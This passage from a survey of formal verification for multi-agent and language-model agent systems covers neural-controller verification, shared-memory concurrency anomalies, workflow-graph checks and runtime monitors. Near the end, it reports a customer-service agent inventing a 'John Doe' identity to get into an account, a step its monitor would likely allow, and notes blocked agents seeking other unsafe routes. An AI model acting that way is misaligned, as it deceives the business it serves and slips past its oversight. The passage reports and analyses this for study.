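Each extra step adds a lot of computation because the program must cover both of the first pilot's accelerations in every situation reached so far. It follows two situations after one step and 32 after five, each with its own copies of the networks. These counts are the same in all four columns, so something else must make some starts so much harder. In the last two columns, the second aircraft is already above the first and climbing away. In the first two, the aircraft are nearly level or about to pass through each other's height, which probably leaves more units and more advice undecided.

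Adding agents must also increase the computation needed for verification, since each agent brings its own networks and choices. These two studies can't show by how much, because the one with a second aircraft also used larger networks and checked a different kind of property.

Collisions involve two agents at a time, so a verifier can check a larger group pair by pair. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) calculate in advance the relative positions from which each pair could collide, so the agents need only a quick check during operation. Dong et al. demonstrated this with up to ten agents (45 pairs). Checking pairs doesn't work for properties of the whole group, such as staying connected.

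### Removing the time limit

Akintunde and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it will ever reach a given state, even if the system has only one agent and its environment has no uncertainty. As in the proof about rows of agents, the system simulates a Turing machine, but here the digits of one real number store the tape to the left of the head and the digits of another store the tape to the right. Moving the head means shifting digits from one number to the other, which ReLU units can do. A physical computer stores only finitely many digits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a system running on one, but such a system still has far too many states to search.

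Proofs that cover unlimited time are still possible for particular systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an earlier proof of which advice is safe in which situations. The verifier then only has to show that the network always gives advice from the safe set, without chaining steps together. This check found unsafe advice in VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units. In one case, the advice is first to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that rate.

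Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, 2025) verify properties that have no time limit for several agents at once, including agents whose networks have memory. On properties with a time limit, their method is about ten times faster than earlier ones. But because of the undecidability result, every such method must fail to give an answer for some systems.

### Any number of learning agents

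*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes the limit on the number of agents but keeps the limit on time. It combines linear constraints with the kind of abstraction used for the beta algorithm, which follows a few named agents individually and groups the others together. All agents use the same network.

They tested the method on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. In each round, an agent loses two points if it guards and gains one if it rests, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. An agent dies when it has no points left. The network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest.

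One property was that at least two agents can survive for a given number of rounds if the volunteers choose well. Two agents are enough for two rounds, but three, four or five rounds require at least three agents, which makes three the emergence threshold.

A hand calculation shows why. Two agents who take turns guarding both have two points after the second round, so the next guard dies. With three agents, the two who rest together gain as much as the guard loses, so all three can keep taking turns. If the network makes agents volunteer at three and four points, they can continue forever, but VenMAS verified this only for up to five rounds.

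A stricter property requires the named agents to survive no matter what the volunteers choose. It fails after one round in colonies of every size, because all the volunteers may rest and lose their three points. Training agents to volunteer therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them will guard.

The network in this game has two hidden layers of four units and only 38 parameters, yet checking six individual agents over four rounds took more than an hour. The abstract model avoids the growing number of agents, but with three named agents its running time still rose from under two seconds for one round to 37 minutes for five, and six rounds exceeded the time limit. The method cannot determine whether a colony can survive forever, because the general problem with unlimited rounds is undecidable even for one agent.

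### From thousands of parameters to billions

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they examine a single pass through the network instead of a chain of steps. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest in single-pass verification. The most successful tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds, and split undecided cases until they reach an answer. Earlier tools ran for days without verifying some of the aircraft networks with 300 units. The contest now sets a time limit of under two minutes per task on these networks. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate contest for networks that control a physical system over time.

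| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding game | 38 | 1 |
| Two-aircraft VerticalCAS, each network | about 13,000 | 4 |
| Vision transformers in the 2025 contest | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, largest in the 2025 contest | 138 million | 150,528 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 175 billion | text |

Four of the seven ranked tools entered the benchmark for VGGNet16, an image classifier. GPT-3 has nearly 1,300 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, and some language models released in 2025 had about a trillion.

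The comparison with VGGNet16 understates the gap because some of the VGGNet16 tasks change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units settled. Another contest benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, making it harder to verify.

The vision transformers are a better comparison for language models, which are also transformers. The contest versions have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. GPT-3 is more than two million times larger. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, obtained tighter bounds for transformers, especially deeper ones, but verifying a model the size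 of GPT-3 will take more than tighter bounds.

A language model also produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 successive steps through the network, whereas the aircraft studies covered at most ten.

Even for small networks, the reliability of a result depends on the verifier. In the contest's main track, three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

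### What would count as safe text?

Even if a verifier could handle a language model of any size, someone would still have to state the property to be verified. For the aircraft, this property is an inequality about height, and for an image classifier it is usually that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Harm is also hard to define by listing forbidden outputs, because the same instructions for mixing chemicals may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

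Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of which text inputs and outputs are safe. Kaulen and colleagues note that they have not agreed on common benchmarks for verifying language systems either. To help fill this gap, the contest includes safeNLP, which covers the two narrow tasks of recognising medical queries and recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human.

SafeNLP includes variants of a sentence that have the same meaning, made for example by changing letters or rephrasing it. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in 30-dimensional space. The verifier then checks that a classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these points. The classifier has 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters.

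This is a precise property, but it covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the answer the property requires is wrong. A larger verifier would solve neither problem, because both come from using a box of numbers to represent the meaning of a sentence.

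Requirements about an agent's actions are easier to write down. "Never delete a file outside this folder" refers to a specific command and location, and software can check it without knowing how the language model works.

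## Language-model agents sharing memory and tools: verifying the software between them

A rule about deletions can hold whatever the language model does, because the model only produces text requesting a deletion, and ordinary software carries it out. Suppose this software rejects any request that concerns a file outside the permitted folder. A verifier can then treat the model as a component that may return any text, and check how the software responds to every possible request. If no request leads to a forbidden deletion, the rule holds for any language model.

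This makes classical methods usable again, because they no longer have to analyse the model's billions of parameters. Some alarms may be false, as with any model that allows runs the real system would never produce. The method also can't show that the agents achieve anything. A component that may return anything may return nonsense forever, so the property "the task eventually gets done" fails the check. A permitted action can still be the wrong one, such as deleting the wrong file inside the folder.

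### Booking the wrong week

Agents that share memory can also cause errors when their permitted actions overlap in time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) begins with a constructed example in which a flight-booking agent and a hotel-booking agent share a record of a trip. The flight agent reads the date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through a third agent. The flight agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

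Khan divides every operation into three phases.

1. **Read:** the agent copies the memory cells it needs and the list of available tools.
2. **Generate:** the language model works out what to write and which tool to call, which takes seconds or minutes.
3. **Write:** the software saves all the changes to shared memory in one indivisible step.

This resembles the look-compute-move cycle of the gathering robots, and it fails in the same way when an agent acts on an outdated snapshot. Databases have the same problem, but they usually need to protect a record only briefly, whereas a language model may take minutes to generate its output.

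Khan formalises four anomalies.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent saves work based on a value that another agent has since changed | The flight booking |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call | A payment service closes while the agent fills in the order |
| Causal cascade | The system cancels an operation but keeps work that relied on it | A manager withdraws a plan, but the resulting order stands |
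| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested | A website opens before its database exists |

A fifth, in which agents read conflicting copies of the same memory, needs a model with several copies, so Khan treats it separately.

Khan described the system in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems, and used its model checker, TLC, to look for each anomaly. The models had two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. TLC found all four anomalies. In the counterexample for stale generation, agent 2 reads an empty cell, agent 1 fills it, and agent 2 then saves a result based on its earlier read.

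Each anomaly involves only one or two operations, so it can also occur in any larger system, where the extra agents may do nothing. As with small robot swarms, finding no anomalies in a small system would not rule them out in larger ones. When Khan enlarged one related model to three agents, TLC explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

The searches also showed that accurate reading alone does not prevent stale generation. The flight agent's copy of the date was correct when the agent made it. The software must make sure that the value has not changed by the time the agent saves its work.

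### Guarding the shared memory

Two standard methods, both borrowed from databases, prevent an agent from saving work based on outdated values. With locking, an agent reserves the cells of shared memory it needs before reading them, and no other agent can use them until it has finished. With validation, agents work without reserving cells, and the software compares the values each agent read with the current ones before saving its work. If any have changed, the software rejects the work and the agent has to generate it again.

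Validation would reject the record of the 14 June booking, but it would prevent the booking itself only if the software waited for the check to pass before sending the request to the airline. In Khan's model, emails, payments and other outside effects are not part of the indivisible write, and cancelling the write does not undo them.

Khan arranges the guarantees in five levels. Level 0 guarantees nothing, and Levels 1 to 4 add protection against stale generation, cascades, reordering and phantom tools, in that order. The order is a practical choice, and the other 23 possible orders would be equally valid.

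To prove that the guards work, Khan used Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs. Verus verified all 274 proof obligations, the separate statements it had to prove. Some show that the detection programs match their formal definitions, and others show that a guard keeps an anomaly out of every reachable state. Because these are proofs rather than searches, they aren't limited to two agents and four operations.

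The total gives little information about how much each proof establishes. One theorem, for example, shows that actions can't finish in the wrong order if each must finish before the next starts. Khan calls this result definitional and adds a stronger one for actions that run at the same time.

The proofs also rest on assumptions that Khan lists: two axioms about how the program represents text, and three unproved statements about the lock that stops two parts of the program from changing memory at once. The higher levels have also had less practical testing. Khan ran the guards against stale generation with live agents, but tested the guards against reordering and phantom tools mainly on artificial schedules.

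### Faults in existing agent software

According to an open bug report for deer-flow, ByteDance's widely used agent application, the to-do list is visible during a run but disappears when the run ends. A later step in the workflow sends an update with an empty to-do field. LangGraph, the underlying framework, keeps only the latest value by default, so the empty field replaces the list without an error message.

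This fault, called a lost update, is more basic than the four anomalies. Khan reproduced it with two to-do items, without needing a language model, and showed that both items survive if the software merges updates instead of replacing the old value. A machine-checked proof shows that appending every update never loses a contribution. However, the repair clashed with another component that had declared the same list with a different type, so the rule only helps if every component that uses the list agrees on it.

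Letta, which lets agents share a block of memory, has a similar weakness. Khan ran six rounds in which four agents each added a step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, as one would expect if only the last write in each round survived.

LangGraph also has a reordering fault. When a language model requests several tool calls in one turn, a standard LangGraph component starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps together in all 30 trials, and the steps took effect out of order in 22 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time, so it never triggered the fault.

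The conversation log lists the results in the order the calls were requested, even when their effects happened in a different order, so a developer reading the log would not notice the mismatch. Running the calls one after another removed the fault in all 33 turns that contained several calls. The tools and their delays were simulated, so these numbers don't measure how often real systems fail.

Stale generation is harder to find in practice. Khan ran the detector on 600 recorded sessions from a public collection and found no cases, but few of those sessions had the kind of shared memory that makes the anomaly possible. Khan's software could not convert another 642 sessions in the collection.

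Khan doesn't count the Letta losses as stale generation either, because Letta shows each agent the current memory before every generation step. This classification is doubtful. To erase another agent's addition, an agent, or the software acting for it, must write back a version it read before the addition, which seems to fit the definition of stale generation exactly.

### Withdrawn plans and the price of protection

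To test the guard against cascades, Khan had a planner write a plan, an executor act on it and a supervisor decide whether to withdraw it. Three older language models each ran 200 sessions. The supervisors withdrew no plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2, for a total of 120.

Khan replayed each session through guarded and unguarded memory. In all 120 sessions, the unguarded memory kept the executor's result after the plan was withdrawn, and the guarded memory cancelled it. Both outcomes follow from the design, because the guard always cancels work that depends on a withdrawn plan and the unguarded version never does. The experiment shows that the verified method runs on real agents' output, but it adds little to the proof. The protection also loses work, since the guard cancelled one in five executor results overall and nearly half with Llama 3.2.

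For stale generation, Khan compared the guards on three tasks with GPT-4o, using 100 sessions for each combination.

| Guard | Two agents edit one document | Planner, then executor | Three agents handle a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

*Share of sessions with stale generation.*

Khan designed the tasks to differ in this way, so the first row does not show how common the anomaly is. The remaining 3% arose because this version of validation skips agents that write nothing. One agent read an old ticket and passed its conclusion to the next agent without saving anything. A stricter version checks these agents too, and Khan proved that it prevents the remaining anomalies.

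Locking raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference to the other two. Validation seemed to add much less, about 8% more tokens on one task, but Khan set the chance of rejection at 5% in that experiment, so the figure partly reflects that setting. The discussion of overhead also refers to the strict version of validation but quotes the weaker version's 97% success rate, so it isn't clear which version the overhead applies to.

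In a more informative test, up to 16 agents competed for the same memory. Extra token use rose linearly with the share of attempts that the software rejected, at about 1.08 times that share. If the software rejects one attempt in ten, the agents use about 11% more tokens, and if it rejects half, they use 54% more. Extra token use in a large network would therefore depend mostly on how many agents try to change the same cell at once.

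### When the same input gives different outputs

Khan's model assumes that a language model always returns the same output for the same input. Real models usually generate text partly at random, and settings meant to remove this randomness don't remove all of it. Some workflow engines meet the assumption in a limited sense, by recording each result and reusing it when they replay a run after a crash.

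The proofs don't use the assumption, so they hold without it. In the TLA+ model an agent may write any value, and the Verus theorems cover every value. Guarded memory therefore rejects work based on a value that has since changed, however random the language model's output is.

Without the assumption, however, an alarm no longer shows that the old value changed an agent's decision, because the agent might have made the same decision with the new one. Khan measured how often this happens by giving agents the new value and comparing their decisions.

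| Agent | Alarms in which the new value changed the decision |
|---|---|
| Agent assigning a priority, in a controlled test | 150 of 200 |
| Reviewer of a shared document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

Random variation could account for some of these changes. It probably had little effect in the controlled test, because values that called for the same priority did not change the decision. Of the 143 alarms in the document task, only the reviewer's 43 mattered, so a guard that acted on every alarm would mostly repeat work unnecessarily. Random variation also makes a session without an alarm weaker evidence, since another session with the same input might go differently.

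For a leaderless network, a more serious assumption is that every read and write goes through one guarded store. All the agents then depend on this software, and an agent that sends the trip date in a private message bypasses it. The guard also doesn't check whether a value is true. If an agent invents a date and saves it, the others will work from a date that is current but wrong. Khan excludes hostile agents for this reason.

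### Workflows fixed in advance

Some systems further restrict their agents to a graph of permitted steps. Each node is a language-model call, a tool, a branching point or a human approval, and arrows show what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them before the agents run.

One check tests whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval. The program deletes every approval node from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach the tool, it returns the path as a counterexample. The search follows every branch regardless of what the language model might decide, so it can't miss a path in the graph, but it may report one the agents would never take.

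These checks are fast because a graph contains only the steps, not the data. Xavier and colleagues checked the structure of an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. Their 18 example workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes. Five of these workflows had structural faults, such as an email that the agent drafts but has no way to send. However, the researchers wrote the examples themselves and included faults on purpose.

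The result depends on reading the graph and the requirement correctly. For LangGraph, the program recognises human approval by searching for "human" in a node's name, so a step called "humanise text" would presumably count. One of the example policies requires approval to follow deployment. As printed, the rule is broken only if a second deployment happens before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and stops without approval would pass. Even a correct version would allow the software to go live before it is approved.

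The method fails when agents choose their own next steps. Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees lapse if the graph changes during a run and nobody checks it again. If any agent may contact any other or call any tool, the graph needs arrows between all the nodes to cover every run, which makes every sensitive tool reachable without approval. Such a network needs runtime monitors, like those on the outdoor drones.

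### Rules for messages between agents

Agents from different organisations also need common rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that these standards cover how messages travel but don't ensure that a negotiation ends well.

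Albayaydh and Zhao wrote the rules of bargaining and auctions as constraints on A2A messages, and added software that checks each message before delivering it. The software checks only the messages that agents actually send. Albayaydh and Zhao deliberately chose this lighter method over full verification, which would cover every sequence of messages the agents could send.

Their auction experiment shows a limit of proofs about protocols. In the type of auction they used, bidding one's true valuation is provably the best strategy. One language model did so in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. The proof shows what a rational bidder should do, but a language model may not bid rationally. Khan's theorems avoid this problem because they hold whatever the model writes.

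AgentVerify, which Khan discusses as related work, comes closer to full protocol verification. It models the software around the agents as a finite state machine, allows the language model to return any output, and model-checks rules about memory, tool calls and MCP use. Dantas and colleagues place it among the studies with a high risk of bias, which are mostly early work with limited evaluation.

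### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, writing proofs took too much labour for most software to be verified this way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

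The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the tested code doesn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, and that the proofs apply to a model of the processor and operating system. Claude has also written long mathematical proofs, producing 13 million lines in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

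Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that nobody has to trust the language model that writes such a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid attempt and the model has to try again. The model can therefore be treated as another component that may return anything.

Someone still has to state the right theorem to prove. "Does not crash" is a simple requirement that suits almost any library, but a network of agents needs its own requirements. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. When language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

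Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, have AI agents propose the missing specifications and a model checker test them. They use compositional verification, which means proving properties of each part under stated assumptions and deriving a property of the whole. In their example, an agent first proposes that a function that reads four bytes from memory is safe if it receives a valid address. The checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable at that address, so the agent changes the condition to require four readable bytes. The function then passes, and all code that calls it must meet the new condition. The checker covers only a limited number of steps.

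An agent could make almost any function pass verification by tightening the condition on its inputs far enough. Sun and colleagues therefore accept a tighter condition only if the inputs from the function's known callers satisfy it. This check doesn't cover callers outside the program, who may still supply inputs that violate the condition, such as only three bytes. In an open network of agents from many organisations, most callers are outside the program.

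## From local checks to a global guarantee: a simulated rescue team of 250 agents

Sun and colleagues used compositional verification on programs too large to check in one piece. The method also suits leaderless networks, where people can usually examine agents one at a time but not all together. However, a property that holds for each agent may not hold for the network. Suppose ten refund agents each follow a rule never to pay a customer more than €100. Each agent passes its own check, but a customer who contacts all ten can still collect €1,000 because no agent sees the total.

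### Assumptions and guarantees

A proof about one agent usually depends on what the others do. Compositional verification states this dependence in a contract, which pairs an assumption about what the agent receives with a guarantee about what it does while the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds within a limit supplied by a policy service. If the policy service is also an agent, the two contracts could look like this.

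| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Policy agent | None | The limit it sends is never more than the customer paid |
| Refund agent | The limit it receives is never more than the customer paid | No refund is more than the customer paid |

A verifier proves separately that each agent satisfies its contract. The policy agent's guarantee is the same as the refund agent's assumption, so the assumption holds and no refund is ever too large. If each agent has 1,000 states, the two proofs cover 2,000 states, whereas a joint model could have a million. With ten such agents, the separate proofs cover 10,000 states, while a joint model could have 10³⁰.

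### Proofs that rely on each other

This argument works because the policy agent assumes nothing. In a leaderless network, agents often depend on each other in both directions. Suppose a bank pays a refund only if two agents endorse it, and each agent endorses a refund only if the other does. A verifier can then prove two statements:

- If every refund that agent 2 endorses is genuine, then every refund that agent 1 endorses is genuine.
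- If every refund that agent 1 endorses is genuine, then every refund that agent 2 endorses is genuine.

Both statements are true, but they don't show that the refunds are genuine. If the agents can act at the same instant, both may endorse a fraudulent claim, each relying on the other. Both assumptions are then false, so neither agent has broken its contract. The reasoning is circular because each proof assumes what the other is supposed to prove.

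Requiring the agents to act in order removes the problem. Suppose an agent may endorse a refund only if the other endorsed it at an earlier step. The first fraudulent endorsement would then need an earlier one, which is impossible, so none can occur. In general, mutual contracts are sound for safety properties if both agents start safely and each guarantees that it will keep its contract at the next step if the other has kept its own so far.

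The same reasoning fails for liveness. Each agent keeps its promise to endorse a genuine refund eventually if the other does, but under the new rule neither can go first, so neither ever endorses it and the customer waits forever.

### Why checking all the agents together is hard

State-space explosion makes the joint check much harder than checking one agent. Dantas and colleagues cite a proof that checking a CTL formula for several agents running concurrently is PSPACE-complete in the size of their programs. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, even if the time grows exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

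Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express requirements about what agents can achieve, such as "agents 1 and 2 can keep the doorway clear whatever agent 3 does". If every agent always sees the complete state, a program can check an ATL formula in time polynomial in the size of the graph of joint states and moves, but that graph grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The problem becomes undecidable if the agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, so that each sees only part of the state but remembers everything it has seen. Dantas and colleagues call this the realistic case, because language-model agents cannot observe each other's reasoning. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so its recall isn't perfect and the undecidability result may not apply. But the number of possible histories would still be far too large to search.

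Two of the 38 studies in the survey verify systems with several agents. Both first merge the agents into a single state machine, which avoids the strategic questions, but the number of states still grows.

### A memory divided into slices

In *Semantic Fusion*, Zaichyk (2026) tries to avoid the joint check by controlling how agents share information. The main example is a rescue team in which search agents look for survivors, relay agents provide radio coverage and rescue agents bring people to safety. The agents coordinate only through shared memory. A common rule set, which Zaichyk calls an ontology, defines the kinds of entry the memory may contain and the constraints they must satisfy. Each agent may read and write only some kinds of entry, called its slice.

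1. An agent reads its own copy of its slice and proposes a change.
2. It checks the proposal against the rules. If the proposal fails, nothing changes.
3. If the proposal passes, the agent updates its copy and announces which entries have changed.
4. Agents whose slices include those entries fetch the change, check it again and update their own copies.

Unlike the verified shared-memory software described earlier, which sends every read and write through one guarded store, Zaichyk's design needs no such store. The "global memory" in the proofs is a mathematical object, the combined result of all accepted changes. Agents may generate proposals in any way, including with a language model, because the rules apply only to the proposals.

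### Why an agent's copy should match the whole

Zaichyk's central theorem compares an agent's copy with the corresponding slice of the global memory. It states that both go through the same changes in the same order, although the copy may lag behind and sometimes pause. This kind of match is called a stuttering bisimulation. The proof considers everything that can happen:

- At the start, the copy and the slice are identical.
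- When the agent makes an accepted change, the change enters both.
- When another agent changes something in the slice, the change enters the global memory first and reaches the copy later.
- A change outside the slice affects neither.

The proof assumes that every relevant change eventually arrives, and that agents apply the changes they fetch exactly once and in the order they entered the global memory. A temporal-logic formula about the slice then holds for the copy exactly when it holds for the global memory, provided it doesn't use the "next" operator (`X`). Because a copy can pause, "next" may refer to different moments in the copy and the global memory. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the rule `G (tool_call ⇒ X verify_output)`.

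The proof seems to have a gap when an agent writes before it has received all earlier changes. Suppose one agent marks a zone as closed, and a rescue agent that hasn't received this change records that it is entering. The rescue agent's copy now shows an open zone with an agent inside. The global memory went from "open and empty" to "closed and empty" to "closed with an agent inside", so it never contained what the copy shows. The assumption about order covers only the changes an agent fetches, not those it makes itself. Agents would also have to fetch all earlier changes before writing, which Khan's guards against stale generation enforce.

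Changes that are valid separately can also conflict. If the rules allow only one rescuer per survivor, two rescue agents may both see the same unassigned survivor and assign themselves, just as the two doorway agents both saw an empty doorway. Zaichyk's proof that the global memory always obeys the rules assumes that valid changes remain valid when combined.

### Which properties extend to the whole team

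Another theorem is meant to connect local checks to a global guarantee. It states that if every agent's run satisfies a safety property, and the slices together cover the ontology, then the whole system satisfies the property. The proof picks an agent whose slice contains something involved in a supposed violation. It then assumes that the property mentions only entries in that agent's slice, but the theorem's main statement doesn't include this restriction.

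The restriction matters in the doorway example. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each have a slice containing only their own position. Together the slices cover everything, but neither agent can evaluate `G ¬(D1 ∧ D2)`, so both could be in the doorway without either copy showing a violation.

A designer can enlarge a slice until it contains everything the property refers to, but larger slices require more messages. In Zaichyk's test with 200 agents, one change required 201 messages when every slice included the changed entry, but only about 21 when a tenth of the slices did. To check a property of the whole team, at least one agent would have to follow every agent's entries, which would remove much of the benefit of using slices.

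Zaichyk also states a probabilistic version, in which a property that holds for every agent with probability at least p also holds for the system with probability at least p. This too works only for a property that fits in one slice. If 250 agents each independently satisfy a separate property with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

### What the simulation tested

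Zaichyk simulated 50 search agents, 100 relay agents and 100 rescue agents on a grid of zones. All of them followed short scripts with some random choices, and none was a language model. A search agent worked through its list of zones and reported a survivor in each with probability 0.3. Relay agents moved to zones with reported survivors. A rescue agent started only if its copy showed an active relay in the zone and no higher bid from another rescue agent. Zaichyk removed two agents partway through to see whether the rest could continue.

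The team processed 11,325 updates and accepted no invalid ones. The agents' copies matched their slices of the global memory, allowing for delays, and the loss of two agents caused no inconsistencies. The scripts never generated an invalid proposal, so the rule check was tested only on three that Zaichyk injected, all of which the agents rejected. This is weak evidence about the check, since one that missed 63% of invalid proposals at random would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

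A separate test measured how long copies stayed out of date when messages got through with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Zaichyk's fitted curves imply that roughly one delay in ten lasted more than 50 of the simulation's 100 steps. The copies tend to catch up, as the theory predicts, but until then an agent acts on old information.

### Actions and facts that the rules don't cover

The rules govern what agents write to the shared memory, and Zaichyk notes that physical actions may happen independently of it. Two rescue vehicles can collide without breaking any of these rules. If the rules forbid entries that put two vehicles in the same place, the check would reject an accurate report of the collision, and the memory would stay consistent but omit the collision.

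As in Khan's guarded memory, a valid entry can still be false. The simulated world contains no survivors, only random reports of them, and the check accepts every report in the correct form.

To make the check more reliable, Zaichyk considers having several agents validate each proposal. If three agents each wrongly accept an invalid proposal with probability 0.02, and their errors are independent, all three accept it with probability 0.02³, or eight in a million. But agents built on the same language model often share weaknesses. If they all fail on the same proposals, the probability stays at 0.02. A Byzantine agent might also skip the check.

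### Blocking actions before they happen

A runtime monitor can control agents' actions if every action has to pass through it. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature form of enforcement. A monitor called AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds per rule. Another, Agent-C, steers the language model towards permitted tool calls while the model is generating them. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

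These monitors check single actions or short sequences. They can't assess actions the agent hasn't chosen yet, so they may allow a step after which every way of finishing the task breaks a rule. Their overhead is also hard to compare, because only one of the six monitors in the survey's comparison has exact reported figures.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking affects whole tasks in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The conversations used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest setup, the same language model also acted as the monitor, with the company's rules in its instructions. After three rejections in a row, the action went through anyway, though this was rare. In the shop conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, the monitor intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules.

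| Model and domain | Completed, no monitor | Completed safely, no monitor | Completed, monitor | Completed safely, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In each of these settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, although a monitor without the company's rules reached 5.3% with GLM-4-9B at the airline. Monitoring also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

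In the table, safe completion was already close to zero without a monitor, and it rose slightly with one in three of the four rows. These results don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe completion. They attribute the reduction to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes.

Invented identities were the main problem. In one unmonitored conversation, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The monitor's published instructions are to approve all such lookups, because agents need them to identify customers. The monitor was therefore likely to let through the step at which agents cheated, and the 94.1% is very unlikely to include these cases.

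Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, the lowest of four levels, which means the true figures are likely to be substantially different. The finding comes from one study of one narrow kind of task, and nobody has replicated its numbers.

Ordinary code can work better than a language model as a monitor. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks that compare an agent's request with an airline's database before anything changes. Task success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment. The checks required no extra calls to a language model. They didn't help in a shop whose tools already enforced the rules.

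Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a booking could be cancelled, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. The check on baggage was right 40 of the 42 times it blocked one. Because these checks are code, they would also enforce a bad rule every time.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further by requiring the agent to attach to every tool call a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program checks the proof before running the call. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run and the agent receives the reason, so it can try again. To fulfil the contract, the agent must prove that it has reached the goal. The proofs rely on models of what the tools do, so they can't rule out harm from a tool that behaves differently from its model.

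Both customer service experiments tested a single agent with a simulated customer, so they do not show how monitors perform in a network. If ten refund agents each had their own monitor with a €100 limit, the monitors would together approve payments of up to €1,000. To prevent this, they would need a shared, up-to-date total.

### Turning requirements into formulas

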